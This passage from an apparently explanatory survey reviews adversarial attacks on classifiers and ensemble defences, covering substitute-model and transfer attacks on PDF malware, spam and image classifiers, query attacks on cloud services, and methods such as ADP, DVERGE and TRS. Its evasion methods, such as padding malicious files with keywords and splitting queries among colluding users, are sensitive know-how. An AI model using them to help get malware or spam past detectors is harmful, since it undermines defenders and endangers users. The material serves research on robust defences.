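Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag (2022) disputed experimental results of this kind in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. The usual attack on a mixture follows the gradient of the members' average loss, a measure of how wrong their answers are. Suppose a mixture has two members, and moving an input left fools one while moving it right fools the other. The two gradients can cancel out, so the attack leaves the input where it is and the mixture appears safe, even though moving the input in either direction would have fooled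 it half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that handles the members one at a time, and found that randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single network trained to resist attacks.

Their next paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), identified when a mixture can outperform its best member and proposed a training method based on that result. They reported that ensembles trained this way withstood strong attacks. Randomisation can therefore help, but only if the designer makes the members hard to fool with the same change.

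Even then, a fixed rule may do as well. In the example with two filters, suppose that each flags 1% of legitimate email and that they never flag the same legitimate message. The defender could combine them in three ways:

| Rule | Spam that gets through | Legitimate email flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either filter does (OR) | 10 of 100 | 2% |
| Flag only if both filters do | 80 of 100 | 0% |
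| Toss a coin for each email | 45 of 100 | 1% |

The coin toss is exactly halfway between the two fixed rules on both kinds of error. So however the defender weighs missed spam against false positives, at least one of the fixed rules is as good as the coin toss. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Lucas Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that for any randomised classifier with two labels, there is a fixed classifier that is at least as robust.

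A defender with a strict limit on false positives might still prefer the coin toss. A 1% limit rules out the OR rule, and the coin toss stops more spam than either filter alone or the rule that requires both to agree. Randomisation can also help if the attacker is penalised for each attempt. Pinot and colleagues' attacker incurs a penalty for altering inputs. The spammer in Biggio and colleagues' example faced a similar penalty and gave up because a change that worked only half the time was not worth making.

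## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

Pinot and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every classifier in the mixture. Most real attackers know far less, but they can prepare the attack on a substitute model, as Šrndić and Laskov did against PDFrate. They then don't need to understand the target, even if it is complex, as long as changes that fool the substitute tend to fool the target too. Vorobeychik and Li's theory does not settle whether they do.

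### A substitute trained on 100 files

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, trained SVMs and neural networks to detect malicious PDF files from the counts of about 100 keywords. One simulated attacker knew the classifier completely. Another knew the features and the type of classifier, but had neither the trained model nor its training data. This second attacker collected 100 other files, a fifth of the number used to train the target classifier, labelled them with the target's outputs, and trained a substitute of the same type.

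The attacker then looked for the version x of a malicious file x⁰ that

minimises ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where ĝ is the substitute's score and d is the number of keywords added. The search keeps lowering the score even after the substitute has accepted the file. A file that only just passes the substitute might fail on the target, so a wide margin makes up for some of the differences between them.

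A substitute is least reliable where it had no training examples. The search could easily end in such a region, with a file that only the substitute accepts. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known benign files:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), summed over n benign files xᵢ.

Here λ is the importance of resemblance, and h controls how quickly the reward fades with distance.

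With ĝ alone, the attacker who had 100 files evaded the classifiers only slightly less often than the white-box attacker, who had perfect knowledge. The white-box attacker almost always evaded linear SVMs after adding 5 to 10 keywords. Nonlinear SVMs were harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much harder still. But a neural network's score is almost flat far from its boundary, so for most files the search stopped before making any progress. Rewarding resemblance to benign files guided the search through these flat regions, and both attackers then evaded the networks much more often. Some of the complex model's apparent robustness therefore came from a weak attack, as it did with Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector.

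The attacker had an advantage because its 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training files. But it hardly needed the target's labels for them. Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the files' true labels, because the target had labelled almost all of them correctly.

### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker may not have even 100 labelled files, or may face a target that took tens of thousands of examples to train. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the attacker can create most of the training examples artificially. The attacker starts with a few typical inputs, asks the target to label them, and trains a first, poor substitute. For each input x, the attacker then creates a new one,

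x + λ · sign(∂F/∂x),

where F is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is a small step. This moves every feature slightly in the direction that changes the substitute's output. The attacker asks the target to label the new inputs, retrains the substitute on the enlarged set, and repeats the process. The queries therefore concentrate on changes that matter to the answer. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose the new inputs, the substitutes failed to learn.

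Each round doubles the number of examples, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The attacker can save queries by adding a fixed number of new inputs in the later rounds. Adding 400 inputs per round after the third brings the total for six rounds to 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries.

Papernot and colleagues tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks automatically. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and received access to a network that was 94.97% accurate, but no information about its design. They then prepared altered images on a substitute with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the substitute's error:

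x* = x + ε · sign(∇c(x)),

where c measures the error. With ε = 0.3, each pixel changes by up to 30% of the range from black to white, and people can still read the digits.

One substitute, which started from 150 images in the standard test set, labelled 81% of ordinary digits correctly. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the images prepared on this substitute. Another substitute started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop's trackpad. It labelled only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, but the network still misclassified 78.72% of the images prepared on this second substitute.

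Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, repeated the attack on similar services from Amazon and Google, using both neural networks and logistic regression as substitutes. The table gives the share of altered images that each service misclassified. The services misclassified about 8% of unaltered images.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
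|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These results provide little evidence about complex targets. Amazon's service used logistic regression, a linear method, according to its documentation, and Google did not disclose which method its service used. The researchers had also supplied the training data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that this Google service learned from its users' data, unlike Google Cloud Vision, which the company had trained on large amounts of its own data.

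The attack needed more queries on a harder task, a network that recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign in larger images. It started with 500 or 1,000 images, and six rounds of doubling would bring the total to 32,000 or 64,000 queries. The network misclassified between 64% and 69% of the altered images at ε = 0.3. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a defender can make the attack harder by using inputs with more features or a more complex model, since both increase the number of queries. This supports complexity as a defence, but only against attackers who have to learn by querying. Papernot and colleagues also note that several colluding users can share the queries, which makes the attack hard to detect.

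### When a substitute works better than a direct attack

An attack prepared on a substitute model can fool the target even when the same attack prepared on the target fails. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on both ordinary and altered images, a defence known as adversarial training, and attacked it both ways. The table shows how often it misclassified the images altered by each attack.

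| ε in training | ε in the attack | Prepared on the target itself | Prepared on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

A white-box attacker should never do worse than one who knows less, since they could also use a substitute. Papernot and colleagues explain that training on inputs with small changes hides the target's useful gradient without removing its weaknesses, an effect they call gradient masking. The substitute has not had the same training, so its gradient still points to those weaknesses. A classifier that is only hard to attack directly, such as an ensemble of decision trees, may also be vulnerable to attacks prepared on a substitute.

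Training on larger changes almost stopped the attack from transferring when ε was 0.3. Attacks therefore do not transfer to every target, although this defence was tested against only one simple attack. The protection came from training on the changes the attacker would make, without adding ensemble members or features.

### An ensemble of five types of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow also measured how well attacks transfer between types of model. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression model, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. They combined the five into an ensemble that outputs the most common label.

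The ensemble misclassified at most 44.14% of the altered images, whichever member the attacker had prepared them on. It did worst on images prepared on logistic regression. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of those images and the decision tree 87.42%, so the ensemble made about half as many mistakes as either. The decision tree misclassified at least 47.20% of the images in every test, so the ensemble was always more robust than the tree.

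However, the neural network alone never misclassified more than 38.27% of the images. The ensemble was therefore easier to fool than its best member when the images were prepared on logistic regression, because the weaker members could outvote the neural network.

Logistic regression was part of the ensemble, so the attacker in the test had complete knowledge of one member. But the test did not include an attack designed to fool several members at once, which might have done more damage.

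The ensemble may also have benefited from having ten possible labels. Suppose the altered image shows a 3, and the logistic regression, SVM and decision tree label it an 8, a 5 and a 9. If the other two members still label it a 3, the ensemble gives the right answer with only two votes out of five. A spam filter has only two labels, so three wrong members would always give the same wrong label and outvote the other two.

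The decision tree shows that a model can be hard to imitate and still be easy to fool. Neural network substitutes agreed with the tree on only 49% to 63% of ordinary digits, compared with 77% to 89% for the other four types of model, but the tree was the most vulnerable target in the transfer test. The images in that test came from models trained on the full training data, so the result does not show that a poor imitation of the tree would have been enough to fool it. It is still a reason not to judge a model's security by how hard the model is to imitate.

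### Attackers can use ensembles too

Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2013 that an attacker could build a better substitute by training several models with bagging or random subspaces and averaging their outputs. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had tested the same methods as a defence.

An invented example shows the benefit. A spam filter gives three words weights of 5, 3 and 1, and the spammer wants to delete the heaviest. The spammer trains three substitutes, each on a small sample of emails:

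| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Substitute 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Substitute 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Substitute 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the substitutes | 4.3 | 3 | 1.3 |

With substitute 1 alone, the spammer would delete word B. The average ranks all three words correctly, although only one substitute does. Averaging cancels some of the errors from each small sample.

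Yanpei Liu and colleagues applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They wanted the target to give an image a particular wrong label, which is much harder to achieve by transfer than just any wrong label. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives the quantity that their attack minimises as

−log( Σ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′) ) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖,

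where Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that network i gives to the label the attacker wants, and αᵢ is that network's share of the total. The last term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x. A change that exploits a peculiarity of one network does little to raise the combined probability, so the attack favours changes that work on several networks. Those are more likely to work on a network the attacker has never seen.

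Liu and colleagues tested images prepared on substitute models against Clarifai.com, an image recognition service, without knowing anything about its models or training data. Most of the images intended to get any wrong label did so, whether they were prepared on one network or several. Of the images prepared on several networks to get a particular label, 18% received a label close to the intended one. An exact match was often impossible because Clarifai used a different set of labels from the substitute networks.

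The difficulty of forcing a particular wrong label does not protect most security classifiers, because they have only two labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) observes that targeted and untargeted attacks are the same in that case. For example, a malware detector can misclassify malware only as benign, which is what the attacker wants.

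Later attacks on image classifiers transferred more reliably. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate of over 98.6% for images prepared on four networks together. This average covers seven networks, including those four. Even if the attack always succeeded on the four, its success rate on the other three must have averaged about 97%. However, these attacks can change every pixel slightly, while someone disguising malware has to keep it working.

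### Three measures of transfer

Researchers do not fully understand why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that models trained for the same task learn the same patterns from the data, including some that are useful on ordinary inputs but easy to alter. If this is right, adding more ensemble members trained on the same data will not remove the weakness. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cautions that attacks do not always transfer.

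Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approached the question mathematically. Let ℓ be the target's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, and let ℓ̂ be the substitute's loss. Suppose the attacker can move an input by a straight-line distance of at most ε. If both losses change at a steady rate over that distance, the best attack on the substitute is to move the full distance along its gradient ∇ℓ̂. This raises the target's loss by

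Δℓ = ε · (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ ≤ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖.

The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker could achieve. Demontis and colleagues derive two measures from this formula. The size of the target's gradient,

S = ‖∇ℓ‖,

sets the most that any attack can achieve. The alignment of the two gradients,

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ · ‖∇ℓ‖),

is the fraction of this maximum that an attack on the substitute achieves. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The effect on the target is therefore ε · S · R.

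Suppose the target has two features and its gradient is (3, 4), so that S = 5. A substitute with gradient (4, 3) ranks the features in the wrong order, but R is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the attack achieves 96% of the maximum. Even a substitute with gradient (1, 0), which gives no weight to the more important feature, has R = 3/5 and achieves 60%. This helps explain why inaccurate substitutes can be so useful.

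The third measure is the variability of the substitute's loss. An attacker could have trained the substitute on many different samples from the same source, and each would have produced a slightly different model. The variance of the loss across these models is

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²,

where E is the average over the possible training samples. If V is large, the weak point that the attacker finds may be an accident of one particular sample, and the target is unlikely to share it.

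The formula for S depends on how the attacker measures change. For an attacker who minimises the total change, S is the largest component of the gradient. In a linear classifier, this is the largest weight, so the limit Sec-SVM sets on weights also applies to attacks prepared on a substitute.

### Complex targets and simple substitutes

Demontis and colleagues tested these measures on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of each type of classifier, using several types. Complexity here means how closely a model can fit its training data. They controlled it mainly through regularisation, a penalty or limit in training that keeps a model from fitting every detail. They trained the targets and substitutes on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries.

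For every classifier type that could be attacked directly, the more complex version had larger gradients and was easier for a white-box attacker to evade. This contradicts the claim that complexity protects a classifier. The less complex versions also made better substitutes. Their losses varied less between training samples, and their gradients were usually better aligned with the target's. Attacks on complex substitutes often stopped at a small change that exploited a peculiarity of that one model. Attacks on simple substitutes made larger changes that were more likely to fool other models, and these substitutes worked almost as well when trained on a fifth of the images. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) likewise recommends preparing attacks on a substitute that is smoother than the target.

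An attacker therefore does not need to match the target's complexity. Making the target more complex could even help the attacker if it increases the target's gradients. Demontis and colleagues advise defenders to prefer simpler models, provided they are accurate enough.

That advice does not apply directly to ensembles, because adding members does not necessarily make an ensemble more complex in this sense. Bagging averages out the peculiarities of models trained on different samples, so an ensemble of 50 classifiers can be smoother than any one of them. The comparison also holds only between versions of the same type of classifier. Across types, the nonlinear classifiers tended to be harder to evade than the linear ones, so a flexible boundary is not always a weakness.

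The results for random forests depended on how many features the attacker changed. On the digits, attacks prepared on most other models fooled forests of 30 trees with small changes. One tree tested whether a particular pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Nobody would notice the difference, but it changed the tree's output. Because the attack altered nearly every pixel a little, it was likely to cross some threshold on every path through every tree.

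On Drebin's Android apps, the forests were much more robust. The attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features to each app, and so was unlikely to affect every tree. This is good evidence that a forest can resist attacks prepared on other types of model when the attacker can change only a few features. But those attacks did not search for the features that mattered most to the forest. Kantchelian and colleagues did search for a forest's weakest points, on a different task, and found that the forest was among the easiest classifiers to evade, even when they counted only the number of features changed.

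### Even weights when the attacker has little data

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Gradient Correlation*, retested the idea that ensembles are harder to evade because their weights are more even. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had simulated an attacker with partial knowledge by shuffling the true order of the weights. Zhang and colleagues objected that it was unclear how a real attacker would obtain such an order, and instead had their attacker train a substitute model on either part of the target's training data or a separate set of similar examples.

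The experiments compared single SVMs with ensembles of 100 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. One task was to recognise spam from 200 words, with 1,377 emails for training and a separate 1,377 for the attacker. The other used 1,000 PDF files described by 114 keywords, which the attacker could add but not remove. The attacker changed features in order of importance, as estimated from the substitute model.

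An attacker who had more than about 30% of the spam filter's training emails had to change more words to evade the ensemble than to evade the single SVM. The ensemble was easier to evade when the attacker had less than that, or used any amount of the separate set instead. On the PDF files, the ensembles and the single classifiers took nearly the same number of changes to evade, though the ensembles tended to take slightly fewer when the attacker had little data.

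Zhang and colleagues explain this by how easily the attacker can estimate the target's gradient. They measure it with the gradient correlation,

GC = (1/n) · Σ C(k), summed from k = 1 to n, with C(k) = (g′₁ + … + g′ₖ) / (g₁ + … + gₖ).

Here g₁ to gₙ are the absolute values of the target's gradient for its n features, from largest to smallest, and g′₁ to g′ₙ are the same values ordered by the substitute's ranking of the features. C(k) is therefore the effect of changing the substitute's top k features, as a share of what a white-box attacker would achieve with k changes.

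If the target's gradient has components 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the substitute swaps the top two features, the values of C are 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and GC is 0.94. The ensembles always had a higher GC than the single SVMs. On the spam task, the attacker needed less than half of the training data to imitate an ensemble closely, but more than 80% to do the same for a single SVM.

One reason could be that averaging makes the ensemble more stable, so a substitute trained on different data ends up with similar weights. In Demontis and colleagues' terms, averaging may lower the gradient size S but raise the alignment R. This hurts a white-box attacker, for whom R is already 1, but an attacker with little data may gain more from the better alignment than they lose from the smaller gradient.

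However, GC also rises automatically when weights become more even. If all the target's weights were equal, C(k) would be 1 for any order of the features, even a random one. A high GC therefore does not show that the substitute has learned the ensemble well. The ensemble could have been easier to evade simply because even weights are a disadvantage against an attacker who chooses features poorly, as Biggio, Fumera and Roli found with SpamAssassin.

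Evenly distributed weights can still help against an attack prepared on a substitute model. Sec-SVM kept its advantage over the ordinary SVM when the attacker had to estimate the weights from other apps. The number of features may matter. Sec-SVM used 10,000 features, while Zhang and colleagues had reduced more than 30,000 words to the 200 most informative, so even an attacker who guessed poorly would usually have picked a word that mattered.

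## Neural network ensembles trained to disagree

An ensemble protects against evasion if no single change can fool most of its members. Bagging and the random subspace method leave this to chance, and neural networks that learn from the same data tend to share weaknesses. Several research groups have therefore trained the members of an ensemble together, rewarding them for failing differently.

Most of this work uses small photographs. The attacker can change each pixel by up to a fraction ε of its full range, often 8/255 (about 3%). The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Testing with a weak attack can overstate it.

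### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one. They used a white-box, adaptive attack, which means that they designed it with knowledge of the defence. They tested three combinations:

- Feature squeezing comes from Xu, Evans and Qi, whose search program had evaded PDFrate. It runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few.
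- An ensemble by Abbasi and Gagné has one network that recognises every label and many specialists that each recognise only some of them. Disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence, which serves as a warning.
- He and colleagues built the last combination themselves from three unrelated detectors of altered images. It raises an alarm if any of the three does.

The table gives the average straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

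| Defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

A distance of 1.38 is about the same as turning two of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, although the attack spreads the change over more pixels. The full feature squeezing system required 23% more change than colour reduction alone on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10. An image that passes the full system would usually fool the colour reduction too, so the CIFAR-10 search against colour reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes.

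The specialists raised the distance by 81%, but this may overstate their effect. He and colleagues' attack on the ensemble had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen at random, while the figure of 1.38 seems to come from an attack that accepted any wrong label. When the chosen label was one often confused with the digit, the average distance was only 1.86.

The three detectors failed together because they had similar weaknesses. Images prepared against either of the first two fooled the other about half the time and the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added very little.

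He et al. concluded that combining weak defences does not significantly improve robustness, mainly because the altered images still looked normal to a person. However, the amount of alteration needed rose by more than half in most of these tests. An increase of that size could matter to a spammer, because every changed word may weaken the message.

### Rewarding disagreement about the wrong labels

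The members of these combinations had not learned to make different errors. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) made this a goal of training in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*.

A neural network gives each possible label a probability. In an accurate ensemble, every member should give the right label the highest probability, but the members can divide the rest among the wrong labels differently. Pang and colleagues reasoned that if they do, a change to the input that pushes one member towards a particular wrong label is less likely to push the others towards it.

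To measure this, they remove the right label's probability from each member's output and scale the remaining numbers to form a vector vₖ of length 1. The diversity of K members is the determinant

D = det(G), where Gⱼₖ = vⱼ · vₖ.

D is the square of the volume that the vectors span. It is 0 if two members divide the rest in the same proportions, and 1 if all the vectors are at right angles to each other. For two members, the formula reduces to D = 1 − (v₁ · v₂)².

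Suppose two members look at a photograph of a cat, and the only labels are cat, dog and fox:

| Member 1: cat, dog, fox | Member 2: cat, dog, fox | v₁ · v₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.15, 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.65, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 0.65, 0, 0.35 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the two members assign the wrong labels probabilities of (0.15, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.15). Both vectors have length 0.25, so scaling them to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and D = 1 − 0.96² ≈ 0.08. Both members assign the same probability to the right answer in every row, so D can rise without any loss of accuracy.

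Pang and colleagues call their method adaptive diversity promoting training, or ADP. It trains all the members at once to minimise

Σ ℓₖ − α · H − β · log D,

where ℓₖ is the loss of member k, H is the entropy of the ensemble's average output, and α and β set the importance of the last two terms. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many labels. Without this term, the best solution would be for every member to give the right label a probability of 1, which would leave nothing to divide.

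D is always 0 when the ensemble has more members than there are wrong labels, because the vectors cannot all be linearly independent. ADP as defined here therefore does not suit a spam filter or malware detector, which has only one wrong label for each input.

Pang and colleagues tested an ensemble of three small networks on CIFAR-10. It misclassified 6.56% of unaltered photographs, compared with 6.78% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Two of the attacks they used repeatedly take small steps in the direction that increases the loss, while staying within the permitted range. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the original image, and projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the range.

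| White-box attack | ε | Robust accuracy, ordinary ensemble | Robust accuracy, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.01 | 18.5% | 46.6% |
| BIM | 0.02 | 6.1% | 31.0% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 23.4% | 48.4% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 6.6% | 30.4% |

### An attack that stopped too early

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues noticed several oddities in these results in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Under some attacks, the ensemble seemed more robust than one that had received adversarial training. With BIM at ε = 0.02, for example, Pang and colleagues reported 31.0% for ADP alone and 27.8% for adversarial training alone. BIM also tended to work better than PGD, although PGD's random start usually helps an attack.

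Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps of ε/10 each, so a pixel could move by at most ε in total. If PGD starts a pixel at one end of the permitted range, the pixel has to move by 2ε to reach the other end, which is impossible in ten such steps. BIM starts from the original image, so it could reach the edge of the range only by moving a pixel in the same direction at every step.

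Tramèr and colleagues started from the original evaluation code and the trained networks, and strengthened the attack in stages at ε = 0.01:

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated several times | 0% |

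A different attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It found weaknesses that PGD had missed. Pang and colleagues had tried seven attacks, but three of these, including BIM and PGD, were so similar that when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

The re-evaluation shows that a change of 1% per pixel was enough to defeat the ADP ensemble. It does not rule out that ADP made a difference to the size of the change an attacker needs. An ordinary ensemble had a robust accuracy of 23.4% against the original, unfinished PGD attack, and it might also have fallen to 0% against a stronger one.

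Two other ensembles did little better. One was EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues, in which three networks store their numbers with different precision and take a majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities and reduced robust accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. This attack was crude, since fooling two of the three networks would have been enough to fool the ensemble.

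In an ensemble by Verma and Swami, each label has a code, a row of yes-or-no answers. The ensemble predicts a code and chooses the label whose code is closest. Suppose cat is 00000, dog is 11100, ship is 00111 and car is 11011. Any two codes differ in at least three places, so an attacker has to change at least two answers to get a cat labelled as something else. But one alteration to the image can change both answers. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this ensemble's robust accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%.

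Later work on error-correcting output codes was more encouraging. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, agree that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But they found that code-based ensembles, with changes to the networks' design and more diversity, were more robust to these attacks than ordinary ensembles. An adversarial training method made for code-based ensembles improved their robustness further.

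### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, which Papernot and colleagues had found in their digit classifier. When this happens, the gradient near the original image does not point towards the closest misclassified image.

A majority vote has no useful gradient, and ensembles can mask gradients in other ways. Random changes to the input make the gradient vary from one query to the next. A rule that picks one member's score may switch to another member as the attacker makes progress, which undoes the previous step.

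An attack is probably at fault if it does worse with white-box access than an attack prepared on a substitute model, if it does worse with many steps than with one, or if it ever fails when it can change an image without limit. An unlimited attack should always succeed because it can simply replace the image with something else.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method of Pang and colleagues' ensemble that would encourage gradient masking. Most of the ensemble's apparent robustness disappeared when they ran the same attack for longer and with larger steps.

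### DVERGE

ADP trains members to divide their probabilities differently on ordinary images, but the same change to an image may still fool several of them. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked one member at a time, with ε of about 0.03, and checked whether the altered images also fooled the others. In an ADP ensemble of three, 60% to 70% did.

Their own method, DVERGE, trains each member on the weaknesses of the others. It starts with two training images, such as a dog x and a ship xₛ, and looks for an altered ship z that one layer of member j treats as the dog:

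minimise ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², subject to no pixel of z differing from xₛ by more than ε,

where fⱼ is the output of that layer. A person still sees a ship, but member j is likely to answer "dog". The method then trains the other members to label this image as a ship. Every member takes its turn, so each learns to resist changes that fool the rest. Nothing forces a member to correct its own weakness, and it can go on using patterns that are easy to alter as long as the others do not share them.

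After this training, only 3% to 6% of the images that fooled one member also fooled another. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles of three, five and eight networks and found that larger ensembles were more robust.

For the main black-box test, Yang and colleagues prepared attacks on ordinary ensembles. They made 30 altered versions of each test image, using different substitute models and attack methods, and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble being tested labelled all 30 correctly. DVERGE did better than ADP and the other ensembles on this test. It also did better against a white-box attacker, but they describe its robustness to white-box attacks, and to transferred attacks that make large changes, as "still quite low". The 3% to 6% figure therefore measures how separate the members' weaknesses are, and is a poor guide to how often an attacker who targets all the members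 together will succeed.

### Different gradients and smooth models

A simplified calculation shows why members with separate weaknesses may still be easy to fool together. Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of K members, and each member's score falls at a steady rate g in its own most sensitive direction. If all the members share that direction, moving the input a distance ε lowers the average score by gε. If their directions are at right angles, the gradient of the average has length g/√K, so the best attack on the whole ensemble lowers the score by

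gε / √K.

An attack on only one member lowers the average by gε/K. With three diverse members, an attacker who targets only one must therefore change the input three times as much, while a white-box attacker who targets all three together must change it only √3 ≈ 1.7 times as much. To make the white-box attacker change the input ten times as much, the defender would need 100 members whose directions were all at right angles.

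The calculation assumes that the directions stay the same as the input moves. *TRS* (2021) explains that two decision boundaries can zigzag so that they meet at right angles almost everywhere and still lie very close together. The gradients then look as different as possible, yet one small step crosses both boundaries, so different gradients are evidence of different weaknesses only if the models are smooth.

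The paper calls a model β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two inputs:

‖∇ℓ(x₁) − ∇ℓ(x₂)‖ ≤ β ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

A linear function has a β of 0. For two smooth models, the paper derives a lower limit on the probability that an attack prepared on one transfers to the other, which it summarises as

probability of transfer ≥ C − k · √(1 − S).

S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over all inputs. C and k depend on the attack and on how accurate and smooth the models are. As the gradients become more alike, S approaches 1 and the guaranteed rate of transfer rises. Because C may be too small to guarantee any transfer, the formula is more useful for identifying what affects transfer than for estimating its rate. A separate upper limit shows that attacks transfer little between smooth models whose gradients are at right angles.

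The training method in *TRS* (Transferability Reduced Smooth) penalises both similar gradients between models and abrupt changes in those gradients. Smoothness alone would not be enough, because an attack on one smooth model is more likely to work on another if their gradients are similar. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding that simple models make good substitutes.

The researchers compared it with six other ways of training ensembles, including ADP and DVERGE, and report that it was much more robust against eight white-box attacks. This claim is more relevant than low transfer between members, but it comes from the method's designers. Some of the gain may come from smoothness making each member harder to fool, rather than from disagreement among them.

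### Adversarial training at a similar cost

Adversarial training tries to remove a network's weaknesses instead of giving an ensemble's members different ones. Yang and colleagues say that DVERGE takes about as much computation as adversarial training, because both methods must create altered images throughout training. Their comparison of three ensembles, each with five networks of the same kind, therefore roughly holds computation equal.

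DVERGE alone was the most accurate on unaltered images, followed by DVERGE combined with adversarial training, then adversarial training alone. The combination was more robust than adversarial training alone to transferred attacks, but less robust to white-box attacks with larger changes. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks of a fixed size have limited capacity, and that the patterns that make ensemble members different take up some that could have gone to patterns that are hard to alter.

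This comparison supports training networks to disagree as a defence against black-box attacks and as a way to lose less accuracy, but not as a replacement for adversarial training when the attacker knows the networks. It does not show whether five networks are better than one large one, because all three ensembles had five members. A single network as large as all five together might use its capacity more efficiently.

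A method with a similar name, ensemble adversarial training, produces only one classifier. Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018). It trains a network on altered images generated using several other networks, which are trained in advance and then left unchanged. As *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, this separates the creation of the images from the network in training. That network can't make these images weaker just by hiding its own gradient. The other networks aren't used after training, so an attacker doesn't have to fool them. If the method works, it is evidence for training on more varied examples rather than for using many classifiers at once.

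### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

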